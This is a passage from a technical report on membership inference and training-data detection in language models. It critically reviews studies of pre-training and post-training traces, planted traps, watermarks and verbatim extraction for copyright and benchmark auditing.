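| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |

On WikiMIA-24, the newer models look much easier to test than GPT-3.5, but this set still separates members from non-members by date. A capable model can continue an article about an old event fairly accurately because it was trained on many other sources about the event. It can't do that for an event after its cutoff. The high scores may therefore measure general knowledge of the past.

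Only the other comparison supports the claim about robustness. In it, Hallinan and colleagues paired an article's summary as it stood at the end of 2016 with the same article's summary from 2024 or later. This removes most of the difference in subject, but it may disadvantage the newer models for another reason. GPT-3.5's cutoff was in 2021, and the newer models' were in late 2023. A 2023 copy of an article is likely to be closer to the 2024 version than a 2021 copy, so the newer models may have trained on text very like the supposed non-members. They may also never have trained on the 2016 version. Either would lower the AUROC without improving privacy.

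Hallinan and colleagues tested books only on GPT-3.5 models, so their results do not directly conflict with the O'Reilly study. On those models, AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.91 for the coverage score and 0.68 to 0.85 for DE-COP. The books again came from BookMIA.

Their results for DE-COP outside books are more worrying. On the two Wikipedia sets in the table, its AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.56 across OpenAI's models and the open LLaMA models. On the random split of the Pile, it scored 0.50 for all four Pythia models, while n-gram coverage scored 0.53 or 0.54. Hallinan and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't answer DE-COP's multiple-choice questions reliably. This is plausible for Pythia, but GPT-4o can answer multiple-choice questions, and DE-COP still scored 0.50 and 0.51 for it on the two Wikipedia sets.

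Two features of the set-up may have contributed. The researchers scored short texts one at a time, whereas the O'Reilly study averaged hundreds of paragraphs. They also used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases because they had no access to Claude, so GPT-4o had to pick the original from among its own paraphrases. If models recognise their own writing, this would have raised the baseline and made any effect of memorisation harder to detect.

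### GPT-4o Mini as a control

Rosenblat and colleagues use GPT-4o Mini to address the objection that older books may simply be easier to recognise. Mini has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, so the same books count as older and newer for both. If changes in language explained GPT-4o's score of 0.82, Mini should have scored well too, but it scored only 0.56.

Mini is a reasonable control because it recognised 57% of the unseen passages, more than twice the guessing rate, so an advantage for older books could appear in its results. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have been a poor control, since a model that is almost guessing will do about equally badly on all books.

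But the control works only if both models respond about equally to the difference between older and newer books, and the Wikipedia results give some reason to doubt this. On WikiMIA-24, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.10 higher than Mini's, despite their shared cutoff. When Hallinan and colleagues used two versions of the same articles, both models scored 0.55. The larger model may therefore have gained more from the difference in subject. This is only suggestive, because the two comparisons used different tests and texts, and GPT-4o may also have memorised more of the older articles.

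Something similar could easily happen with technical books. If a book describes software from 2019, a paraphrase of it may get the name of a command slightly wrong. GPT-4o may have learned the right name from public documentation and reject the paraphrase, even if OpenAI never trained it on the book. Mini has probably learned fewer such details. Neither model would have learned these details for software released after the cutoff. GPT-4o would then recognise older books better than newer ones, and Mini would not. A more convincing control would be a model as capable as GPT-4o that was certainly not trained on the older books, but outsiders rarely have one.

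The AI Disclosures Project says its null result on Mini may be due to the model's limited memory, and concludes that its methods may be less useful on smaller models. Mini can still serve as a control, but only for changes in language, since a model too small to memorise a book could still recognise older prose more easily. The difference between GPT-4o's and Mini's results could come from their training data, memorisation or knowledge of the subject, and the study can't separate these explanations.

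### The evidence on which models are hard to test

Rosenblat and colleagues caution that the method is weak on smaller models, more advanced models and some post-trained models. The research they cite supports only part of this claim.

The claim about smaller models is well supported. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) reviews several experiments in which larger models memorised more of their training data and did so faster. For more advanced models, the best evidence is in the O'Reilly study, where the baseline rose from 0.31 to 0.78. But the most advanced of the three models still had the highest AUROC, so the rising baseline is more a reason to worry about future tests than an explanation of a past failure.

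The cited work on post-trained models, if anything, suggests the opposite. Satvaty and colleagues describe experiments by Kassem and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) revealed at least as much training data as base models. *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (Balaji, 2024), an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, does not test membership inference. It argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes ChatGPT's answers less random, and that less random answers tend to contain more information from the training data. For a few sample answers, Balaji estimates that between 73% and 94% of the output corresponds to information in the training data. The estimate depends on an assumed figure for the randomness of English text, and Balaji acknowledges that it could be too high.

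A third citation is a Financial Times column. Neither the survey nor the essay compares membership test results for the same model before and after post-training, which is the experiment needed to support the claim.

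## Post-training: weaker traces of old data, faint traces of new data

A publisher may want to know whether a test can still detect its novel in the pre-training corpus after post-training has changed the model's behaviour. The little evidence available suggests that post-training moderately weakens detection. An examining body may want to know whether a test can detect its questions in the post-training data itself. That depends a lot on whether the developer used them in fine-tuning or in reinforcement learning.

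### Pre-training data behind a chat model

Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to existing text. A model that has learned to answer in tidy paragraphs may assign less probability to the next line of a novel, so its loss on the novel rises. An equal rise on every text would leave the AUROC unchanged, although a threshold chosen on the base model would be wrong. An uneven rise harms the test more because it adds differences in loss unrelated to membership.

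Post-training also changes what the model writes, which affects tests that rely on its output text. Given half a page of a novel, a base model continues the story, while a chat model may summarise the passage, comment on it or stop after two sentences. In *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how assistant-style answers can raise the scores of non-members, pushing some over the threshold.

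Yang and colleagues also ran the same test on one model before and after post-training, an experiment missing from the research cited in the O'Reilly study. The test, VeilProbe, gives the model a passage, turns the relation between the passage and the model's output into a list of numbers, and trains a classifier on those numbers using 50 known members and 50 known non-members. They applied it to 1,900 book passages, first with the base model Qwen2.5-7B and then with its instruction-tuned version, and kept everything else the same. The last row of the table includes a correction they designed to undo the effects of post-training.

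| Model | AUROC | Members caught at 5% false positives | Likelihood ratio of a positive | Likelihood ratio of a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.936 | 68.2% | 13.6 | 0.33 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.888 | 53.6% | 10.7 | 0.49 |
| Instruction-tuned, corrected | 0.917 | 68.6% | 13.7 | 0.33 |

At face value, post-training made the test weaker but still useful. A positive result would raise a 50% chance of membership to 91% after post-training, compared with 93% before. Negative results lose more of their value, as they would lower a 50% chance to 33% instead of 25%.

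But all of these figures are probably too high. The passages come from BookTection, which Duarte and colleagues assembled for DE-COP from older and newer books, so the supposed members and non-members differ in date. VeilProbe's classifier learns from labelled examples of both groups and could be learning to tell old books from new ones. The paper reports no blind baseline to show how much this matters. On WikiMIA, VeilProbe caught 74.8% of members at a 5% false-positive rate with the instruction-tuned Qwen model, while the blind baseline of Das and colleagues caught 94.7%. BookTection's labels are also uncertain, because Qwen2.5 came out in 2024 and could have trained on some of the 2023 books that count as non-members.

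The drop in AUROC from 0.936 to 0.888 doesn't isolate the effect of membership, even though both models were tested on the same passages. Post-training may have made the output less useful for telling when a book was written, which would lower the AUROC even if the trace of training had not changed. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and the classifier had only 100 passages to learn from.

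### How far a correction helps

Yang and colleagues start their correction with texts that the model certainly did not train on. They put ten cues around each text, such as "Answer:", "Reasoning:" or "Summary:". These cues change the form of the model's response but can't change whether the text was in the training data, so any rise in the text's score is spurious. They pick the three cues that cause the largest rises, find the patterns of change that these cues share in VeilProbe's numbers, and shrink those patterns by 70% to 100%. Then they retrain the classifier on the corrected numbers.

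For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, this recovered 60% of the lost AUROC and all of the lost detection rate at 5% false positives. The researchers also tried it on two other post-trained models, three other benchmarks and a second detector. The AUROC rose in all 24 combinations, by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the detection rate rose by 7.0 points.

It is less clear whether the correction undoes post-training. Yang and colleagues report no corrected result for the base model, so the method might improve this kind of classifier whether or not the model was post-trained. They acknowledge that the patterns it removes may come from the datasets or from the detector. They also chose each correction using about half of the non-members and left those texts in the test set, so the correction was tuned to lower the scores of many of the texts that determined the false-positive rate. This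 probably overstates the correction's benefit.

### Hidden from one test, but still stored

A chat model with a weaker score may still retain the text. Satvaty and colleagues cite the finding that chat models can reveal at least as much training data as base models. This finding comes from *Alpaca against Vicuna*, by Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues, and depends on the prompt. In the standard memorisation test, which prompts a model with the opening of a training text, the chat models' continuations usually overlapped less with the original than the base models' did. With other prompts, the chat models could match or exceed their base models.

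For passages from books, the average overlap was 0.208 for the base model Llama and 0.131 for Alpaca, a chat model built on it. With the other prompts, Alpaca's overlap rose to 0.221. A perfect match would score 1, so most of the output was far from a recitation. The researchers had to use a public reconstruction of Llama's training data because Meta had not released the original. Even so, changing the prompts made Alpaca appear to have retained slightly more than Llama instead of much less. Kassem and colleagues warn that the standard test creates "a false sense of higher privacy".

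A publisher who gets a negative result from a chat model therefore can't tell whether the text was absent from the training data or the test failed to detect it. If the developer has also released the base model, testing that is better.

### Testing the post-training data itself

The most realistic test of whether post-training data can be detected is a benchmark from October 2026. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, point out that earlier studies typically trained on small, specialised datasets for several passes, while developers train on large, varied ones for one or a few. They therefore ran all three stages at close to a developer's scale, using the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters:

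- For SFT, they trained the base model on 2.15 million question-and-answer pairs, with two passes over the data.
- For DPO, they made one pass over 260,000 preference pairs, starting from the institute's own SFT model.
- For RL, they ran 450 training steps on a pool of 170,000 prompts, starting from the institute's own DPO model.

Before each stage, they set aside 250 examples from each of four tasks (maths, coding, instruction following and general questions) as non-members, then drew the same number of members from the training data. Two checks showed that the groups differed in very little besides membership. The best of nine blind baselines had an average AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.53 across the tasks. They also trained four models on one task each, and AUROCs were between 0.756 and 0.935 on the task that a model had trained on, but averaged 0.502 on the tasks it hadn't.

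Zhang and colleagues ran 13 tests on the three models. Min-K%++, the version of Min-K% that rescales each token's score, had the best average AUROC, at 0.558. That average covers three stages with very different results. For each stage, the table gives the mean over the four tasks and the best test that used a reference model, which was always the model as it stood before that stage.

| Stage | AUROC of Min-K%++ | Members caught by Min-K%++ at 5% false positives | AUROC of Min-K% with a reference model |
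|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.655 | 24.5% | 0.796 |
| DPO | 0.516 | 6.0% | 0.519 |
| RL | 0.502 | 6.0% | 0.496 |

For DPO and RL, the tests did no better than guessing. With 250 texts in each group, the AUROC for a single task has a standard error of about 0.026, so scattered results such as 0.545 for the RL maths problems are probably noise.

SFT data is much easier to detect. On general questions, Min-K%++ had an AUROC of 0.758 and detected 40.4% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 8 and would raise an even chance of membership to 89%. Detection was harder on coding, with 14.4% of members detected and a likelihood ratio of 2.9. Comparison with a reference model raised the AUROC of Min-K% to between 0.765 and 0.848 on the four tasks. The headline figure of 0.558 therefore understates how detectable SFT data is, at least if the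 tester has token probabilities and a reference model.

A model other than the exact base model can also serve as the reference. On a model fine-tuned on a million examples, the loss test averaged 0.62 alone, 0.70 with the true base model as reference and 0.74 with a small Llama 3.2 chat model. But most substitutes performed poorly on pre-training data.

Membership inference is unlikely to work well without token probabilities for the disputed text. Six of the 13 tests score the model's own reply to a question instead of the original answer, and their AUROCs on SFT data ranged from 0.473 to 0.566. Access to the model's internals may not help much either. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Tülu 3, another open post-trained model. The best AUROCs on two parts of its post-training data were 0.553 and 0.605.

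Membership inference was not noticeably more accurate on a larger model in the one case that Zhang and colleagues could check. They tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus, an open model whose post-training data includes the training questions from two public benchmarks. Using the benchmarks' test questions as non-members, they got a best average AUROC of 0.532 on the smaller model and 0.534 on the larger one.

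### More examples, less trace of each

To find out why earlier studies had better results, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on SFT sets of different sizes, each containing the same members. The last row of the table gives the averages for the main SFT model, which may differ from the others in more than the amount of data. The *entropy* test uses the model's average uncertainty about the next token and ignores the actual next token.

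| SFT examples | Loss test | Entropy test | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.789 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| 100,000 | 0.772 | 0.910 | 0.888 |
| 200,000 | 0.761 | 0.905 | 0.868 |
| 400,000 | 0.662 | 0.598 | 0.743 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.618 | 0.517 | 0.682 |
| 2,150,000 | 0.597 | 0.488 | 0.655 |

Up to 200,000 examples, the amount of data made little difference. Beyond that, the scores fell sharply, and the entropy test went from the best of the three to nearly useless. Dilution alone should produce a smoother decline, so the drop may come at a different amount of data for other models or training settings. But a researcher who tried the entropy test on 10,000 examples would have recommended a method that fails at the scale developers use.

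A poorly chosen comparison group can hide this failure. On the model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, the loss test had an AUROC of 0.718 when it compared maths members with maths non-members. When the non-members were general questions instead, the AUROC rose to 0.968. It was still 0.949 when neither the maths text nor the general questions had been in the training data, because maths text is easier for the model to predict.

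Thresholds also transfer poorly from one kind of data to another. On the same model, a loss threshold tuned on coding examples classified 70.4% of other coding examples correctly, while one tuned on maths examples classified only 51.5% of them correctly, barely better than chance. An examining body would therefore need non-members that closely resemble its own questions, such as unpublished ones from the same series.

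### Why DPO leaves a faint trace

SFT directly lowers the loss on the target answer, which is what the loss test measures. Developers usually compute this loss only on the answer, not the prompt. If an article appears in the SFT data only as part of a prompt, for example as a text to summarise, training does not directly raise its probability.

DPO targets only the gap between the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$. It minimises

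$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the frozen copy, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the capacity formula, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. Both answers can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. In that case a loss test on the preferred answer would point away from membership, although the answer was a member.

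The training signal from each pair also weakens quickly. Its strength is proportional to $1-\sigma(\beta g)$, where $g$ is the difference in square brackets. With $\beta = 5$, as in WildTrace, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.007 once the preferred answer has gained one unit of log-probability relative to the rejected one. Spread over an answer of 300 tokens, one unit is about 0.003 per token, less than half the standard deviation of the difference between Banaei and colleagues' two reference runs of OLMo 2. Some versions of DPO divide by the length of the answer, which would allow larger changes.

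A test designed for preference data should measure the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, called PREMIA. It divides each answer's probability under the target model by its probability under a reference model, then subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the preferred answer's. On the DPO model in WildTrace, PREMIA's average AUROC was at most 0.525.

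### Why RL leaves almost none

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own graded answers. The variant used for WildTrace compares the rewards $r_i$ within a group of answers to one prompt and gives each answer an *advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. It doesn't use the textbook's worked solution, and it uses the wording of the problem only as a prompt. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem leaves no direct trace. Zhang and colleagues chose their RL members only from prompts with non-zero advantages, so unused prompts can't explain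 why the tests failed.

Dai and colleagues tested this on a small scale with Qwen2-7B. They mixed 64 problems from a public maths benchmark into a pool of 640 training prompts and held back another 64 as non-members. The reward depended on the final answer, with a small bonus for correct formatting, and never on the worked solution. For comparison, they also trained the same model on the data with SFT. They then ran the loss test on the worked solutions.

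| Training | AUROC of the loss test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| SFT, one pass | 0.661 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.908 |
| RL, halfway | 0.493 |
| RL, end | 0.494 |

By the end of training, RL had raised the model's loss on the worked solutions by 0.56 for members and by the same amount, to within 0.01, for non-members. The rise therefore did not help the test separate the two groups. The model had probably moved towards its own way of writing solutions and away from the benchmark's.

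After RL, however, the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members. RL on a set of problems may therefore give a model an advantage on them that a loss test can't detect, which is the effect an examining body worries about most. The result is shaky because the confidence interval for the final gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points, and the drop on non-members widened the gap more than the gain on members did.

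Other tests look for changes in the model's behaviour. Self-Critique compares the model's uncertainty across two answers to the same question, and Min-kNN measures how similar repeated answers are. Both assume that RL makes answers to its training prompts unusually uniform. On the RL model in WildTrace, Self-Critique averaged 0.49 and Min-kNN averaged 0.47.

The trace is faint because of this type of reward, not because of reinforcement learning (RL) in general. Dai and colleagues also studied RL with a reward for reconstructing a given text and found an effect specific to members. Rewarding a model for closely matching a reference answer could leave a much clearer trace of that answer than only checking the result.

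### The same preference data under DPO and PPO

Developers can also use preference pairs without training the final model on them. In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a separate *reward model* on the pairs. They then train the main model with RL, typically *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), while the reward model grades its answers. The pairs influence the final model only through these grades.

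Feng and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each preference pair consisted of two Stack Exchange answers, with the one that had more votes treated as preferred. PREMIA's AUROC on whole pairs was 0.93 for the DPO model and 0.52 for the PPO model. The PPO model's answers received a better average reward than the DPO model's, so its lower AUROC was not simply a result of having learned less.

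A small part of the 0.93 may come from a slight difference between the training and evaluation data, since the AUROC was already 0.55 on pairs and 0.61 on rejected answers alone before either kind of preference training.

DPO data was much harder to detect when the task was easy. On film reviews, where the preferred text was the more positive one, PREMIA's AUROC was 0.556 for the DPO version of Mistral and 0.513 for the PPO version. Mistral already picked the preferred review in more than 90% of pairs after a fifth of its first pass through the training data, so it had little left to learn from any single pair. The task was harder for the smallest GPT-2 model, and its DPO data was easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.771.

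PREMIA scored 0.93 on Stack Exchange but 0.525 in WildTrace, so the result for DPO depends heavily on the set-up. The experiments differ in data, model, training method and settings, and it is unclear which difference matters most. Detecting DPO data in one model is therefore weak evidence that it can be detected in another.

Research on recitation supports the same conclusion about the two kinds of training. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) trained Google's 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano-1 to complete code. They counted an example as memorised if the model reproduced it almost exactly and a control model that had not trained on it did not. The control guards against counting code that any competent model would write.

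They also invented 100 file paths that looked like private information, such as a folder bearing someone's full name, and put them into about 1,500 examples labelled as good answers in the reward model's training data. This was a favourable test of whether high rewards could teach the final model to write the paths. The researchers found that the final model was unlikely to memorise data used for the reward model. It could memorise data from the RL stage, but the risk was low and depended on the training settings. Direct training on preference pairs with a relative of DPO made memorisation more likely. The tests may therefore look weak partly because of real differences in what the model stores.

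### Small, repeated fine-tuning

The experiments with a fine-tuned Qwen model showed that attacks work far better when the fine-tuning dataset is small. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026), which reports those experiments, also shows that the fine-tuning method affects how well attacks work.

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which takes fewer computing resources. The researchers used both methods to fine-tune three models on BBC news articles.

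| Model | Parameters | Members caught at 1% false positives, full fine-tuning | Members caught at 1% false positives, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

For Llama 2, the AUROC was 0.999 after full fine-tuning and 0.840 after LoRA. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 99 after full fine-tuning and 17.6 after LoRA, so either would be strong evidence if the false-positive rate held for the disputed text. The difference is much larger for a negative result, which would lower a 50% chance of membership to 1% after full fine-tuning but only to 45% after LoRA.

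Repeated passes over the same data strengthen the trace, although one pass over a small dataset can be enough for detection. In a separate run with GPT-2 XL, the test identified 54.1% of members after one pass and 90.2% after three, again at a 1% false-positive rate.

Restricting the test to wrongly predicted tokens helps because training pushes hardest there. The push on the correct token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.05 gets 19 times the push of one with a probability of 0.95. In three experiments, fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking at 50% to 69% of these positions in members, compared with 40% to 52% in non-members. Where the model already predicted the right token, the gap between members and non-members was four to six times smaller.

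Fine-tuning also lowers a model's loss on non-members from the same source, as mid-training on arXiv papers did. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, measured this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model after three passes over 10,000 educational texts. The loss fell by 0.393 per token on members and by 0.331 on non-members, so about five-sixths of the improvement on members was unrelated to membership.

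Much of that shared improvement comes from a few specialist words whose probability rises enormously, and these can dominate an average. The test therefore slides short windows along the text, checks whether the fine-tuned model predicts each window better than the base model does, and counts each one equally. A word with a huge change then affects only the windows that contain it. Across eleven datasets, the average AUROC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%.

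Both methods need a reference model, ideally the original base model, and token probabilities for the disputed text. They suit cases where a company has adapted a public model and the tester has full query access to the adapted version. Even then, short texts may be wrongly flagged more often. In an experiment with texts of varying length, the non-members that Ilić and colleagues wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. A false-positive rate measured on full articles would therefore understate the risk for a brief email.

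### Whether later stages erase the traces of SFT

Outsiders can rarely test a model straight after SFT, because developers usually release it only after DPO or RL. To see how much of the SFT data's trace survives these later stages, Zhang and colleagues took the model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 examples and trained it further with DPO and then RL, using another 10,000 examples in each stage. After each stage they ran Min-K%++ on the same SFT members and non-members.

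| Model | AUROC for the SFT data | Members caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.857 | 59.8% |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.849 | 58.5% |
| After SFT, DPO and RL | 0.844 | 58.0% |

The trace weakened at each step but largely persisted, with the likelihood ratio of a positive result falling only from 12.0 to 11.6. However, the researchers made the original trace unusually strong by training on the SFT data five times, and their later stages were short. The experiment does not show whether the much fainter trace of one example among 2.15 million would survive a developer's full DPO and RL training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that traces of SFT data declined more after later reinforcement learning.

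Models also seem able to recite memorised text after RL. In the code-completion experiments, most of the examples the model had memorised during fine-tuning remained memorised after RL. Memorisation is a cruder measure than a membership score, and it covers only examples the model had learned well enough to reproduce. For those examples, a tester who finds no difference in loss after RL may still be able to extract the text from the model.

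## Stronger evidence: planted text, extraction and whole collections

Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot know an ordinary membership test's false-positive rate on a commercial model. They accept three kinds of evidence that need no retraining: random strings planted in a text before publication, watermarked text, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. Other researchers combine weak scores across a whole collection of documents, but this is sound only under stricter conditions.

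### Planted strings

A news site could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article it posts. Any other nine-digit number was equally likely to be chosen, so the unused numbers are perfectly matched non-members. To test a model, the site computes the model's loss on the planted number and on the unused ones, then ranks the numbers by loss.

Suppose the publisher writes down 1,000 possible strings and draws one at random to plant in an article. Some of the strings will still have lower loss than others on a model that did not train on the article, but the publisher had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing the one with the lowest loss. A test that counts as positive only when the planted string has the lowest loss therefore has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, whatever the model's size, training data or post-training.

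The k/N bound for an author's drafts uses the same reasoning, but drafts don't meet its conditions because writers publish their best version and other people then quote it. A meaningless hidden string avoids both problems. The publisher needs proof of when it drew the string, for example from depositing the list and the chosen string with a third party. Otherwise the developer could argue that the publisher searched for a string with a low loss and then claimed it was the planted one.

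The bound covers only false positives. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) measures how often the test detects strings that were in the training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues used a language model to generate strings, which they call traps, and planted them in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They put a different trap into each of 6,000 public-domain books, repeating it between 1 and 1,000 times. Training went through the books twice. The non-members were unused strings generated in the same way. The table gives the AUROC of the test that compares CroissantLLM with a reference model, Llama 2 7B.

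| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps with very many copies were clearly detectable. The score of 0.55 for the longest trap may be noise, since it was the same with one copy and with ten. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment. Novelists would not accept that much added text, but a large website could spread the copies over a thousand pages.

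Even with the best result, a test using a single trap has little power. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.748 would put a planted string in the top 0.1% of alternatives only about 1.6% of the time, so the test would miss nearly every trap. A string that did rank first among 1,000 would have a likelihood ratio of about 16.

A publisher can get more statistical power by planting many traps and averaging their ranks. By chance, a trap would beat half of its alternatives on average, and the average over 100 traps would have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Traps as detectable as the best ones in the experiment would beat about 75% of their alternatives, more than eight standard errors above chance. Averaging is valid here because the publisher drew each string independently of the model and of the other strings.

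CroissantLLM was a hard case, with about 2,300 training tokens per parameter. On books without traps, two existing membership tests had AUROCs of only 0.513 and 0.524. Detection takes fewer copies on larger models. *Hubble* inserted passages at random, which is effectively the same as planting text, and 64 copies gave an AUROC of 0.996 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. Neither experiment shows how many copies detection would take on a frontier model.

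Detection also depends on how unusual the planted text is. For the longest traps with 1,000 copies, Meeus and colleagues found that the AUROC rose from about 0.65 for predictable strings to 0.8 for very unusual ones. Storing the model's weights at much lower precision, as developers often do to save memory, reduced the overall AUROC only from 0.748 to 0.697.

Developers may remove traps before training, deliberately or not. Most remove duplicate documents, which does not affect a trap repeated within one document, but some also remove repeated sequences. *Fuzzy* traps, whose copies differ slightly, are designed to survive this. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that current quality filters are also unlikely to remove fuzzy traps, but it does not test most filters and concedes that a developer who looked for traps could remove them.

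A publisher has to plant traps before developers collect a book, so traps can't help with books already collected. The ranking also needs token probabilities, which most commercial chat models no longer return. Post-training doesn't change the false-positive rate. It could weaken the trace, but in the one relevant experiment, most of the trace of a small fine-tuning set survived short rounds of DPO and RL.

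### Watermarked text

A *watermark* spreads the random signal through a whole text. The publisher picks a random secret key that divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then has a language model write the text with a slight preference for green ones. If a developer trains a model on enough of this text, that model's output will also contain slightly more green tokens than expected by chance. The false positive rate is known because the key was chosen at random and is therefore unrelated to the output of a model that never trained on the text.

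Zhang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a passage that contains 28 green tokens, when about 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion. The tester has to ignore green tokens that the model copies from a watermarked prompt.

This test, unlike a ranking by loss, can work on written answers alone, so it suits commercial chat models. But it needs a lot of marked text. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected a watermark with high confidence when 5% of the training text carried it. That is 500 examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000, but 750 billion tokens in a corpus of 15 trillion, which is more than any publisher owns. A watermark is therefore a realistic way to protect a company's manuals or a set of exam solutions against fine-tuning, but not one novel against pre-training. Watermarking also requires the author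 to let a language model choose some of the words.

### Long verbatim passages

*Extraction* means getting a model to reproduce training text in its output. It can prove training without a planted signal, because a long and unusual passage has so many plausible alternatives. Zhang and colleagues approximate the false-positive rate as

$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{\text{number of prompts tried}}{\text{number of plausible outputs}}$$

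If a 50-token passage had only two equally plausible choices at each token, it would have about $10^{15}$ possible versions. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting the right version by luck. This estimate assumes that all the versions are about equally likely, which is roughly true for a paragraph in a novel but not for a copyright notice.

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* shows why shorter matches are risky as evidence of memorization. The experiment gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from after its cutoff, then counted how often the model continued them exactly.

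| Length of match | Members reproduced | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 4.1 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 18.5 |

The false-positive rate for 50 tokens comes from a single "non-member" that turned out to be in the training data, so the true likelihood ratio is probably higher than 18.5. The members are older than the non-members, which may explain part of the difference at 10 tokens but can hardly explain 50 tokens in exact order.

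A failure to reproduce the text has a likelihood ratio of 99.26/99.96, or about 0.993, so it would lower a 50% chance of membership to 49.8%.

A tester who can see token probabilities can calculate how probable the correct continuation is, without waiting for the model to write it. In the same experiment, with the threshold set at a 0.1% false-positive rate, this test caught only about 2.7% of the 50-token members, but a positive result had a likelihood ratio of about 27.

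### Matches that prove less than they seem to

A claimant can get a striking match from a model that memorised nothing if the prompt supplies the text. The simplest case is an instruction to repeat a sentence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* tested this on a chat version of OLMo 2 with 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members, and the model repeated both equally often. A subtler method searches for an unusual prompt that produces a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 for a famous line by the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and also for a remark that a basketball player made years after the model was trained.

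*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) finds both problems, short matches and revealing prompts, in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. That paper reported that fine-tuned versions of three frontier models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The researchers gave each model detailed summaries of short excerpts, collected 100 answers per excerpt and counted every run of five words that also appeared anywhere in the book. For a book of 300 excerpts, that is 30,000 answers, or about a hundred times as much text as the book. The summaries kept the order of the original sentences and often contained exact phrases from them. The researchers discounted overlaps of five words or more with the prompt, but they didn't run the procedure on a book the models could not have seen.

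Cooper wrote the critique after people preparing lawsuits asked about citing the paper. The critique accepts some of the paper's evidence, since some matches ran to hundreds of consecutive words and are real extraction. But those matches don't make the coverage figure more credible. Cooper has worked on rival measures of memorisation and so is not neutral, but anyone can check that the control is missing.

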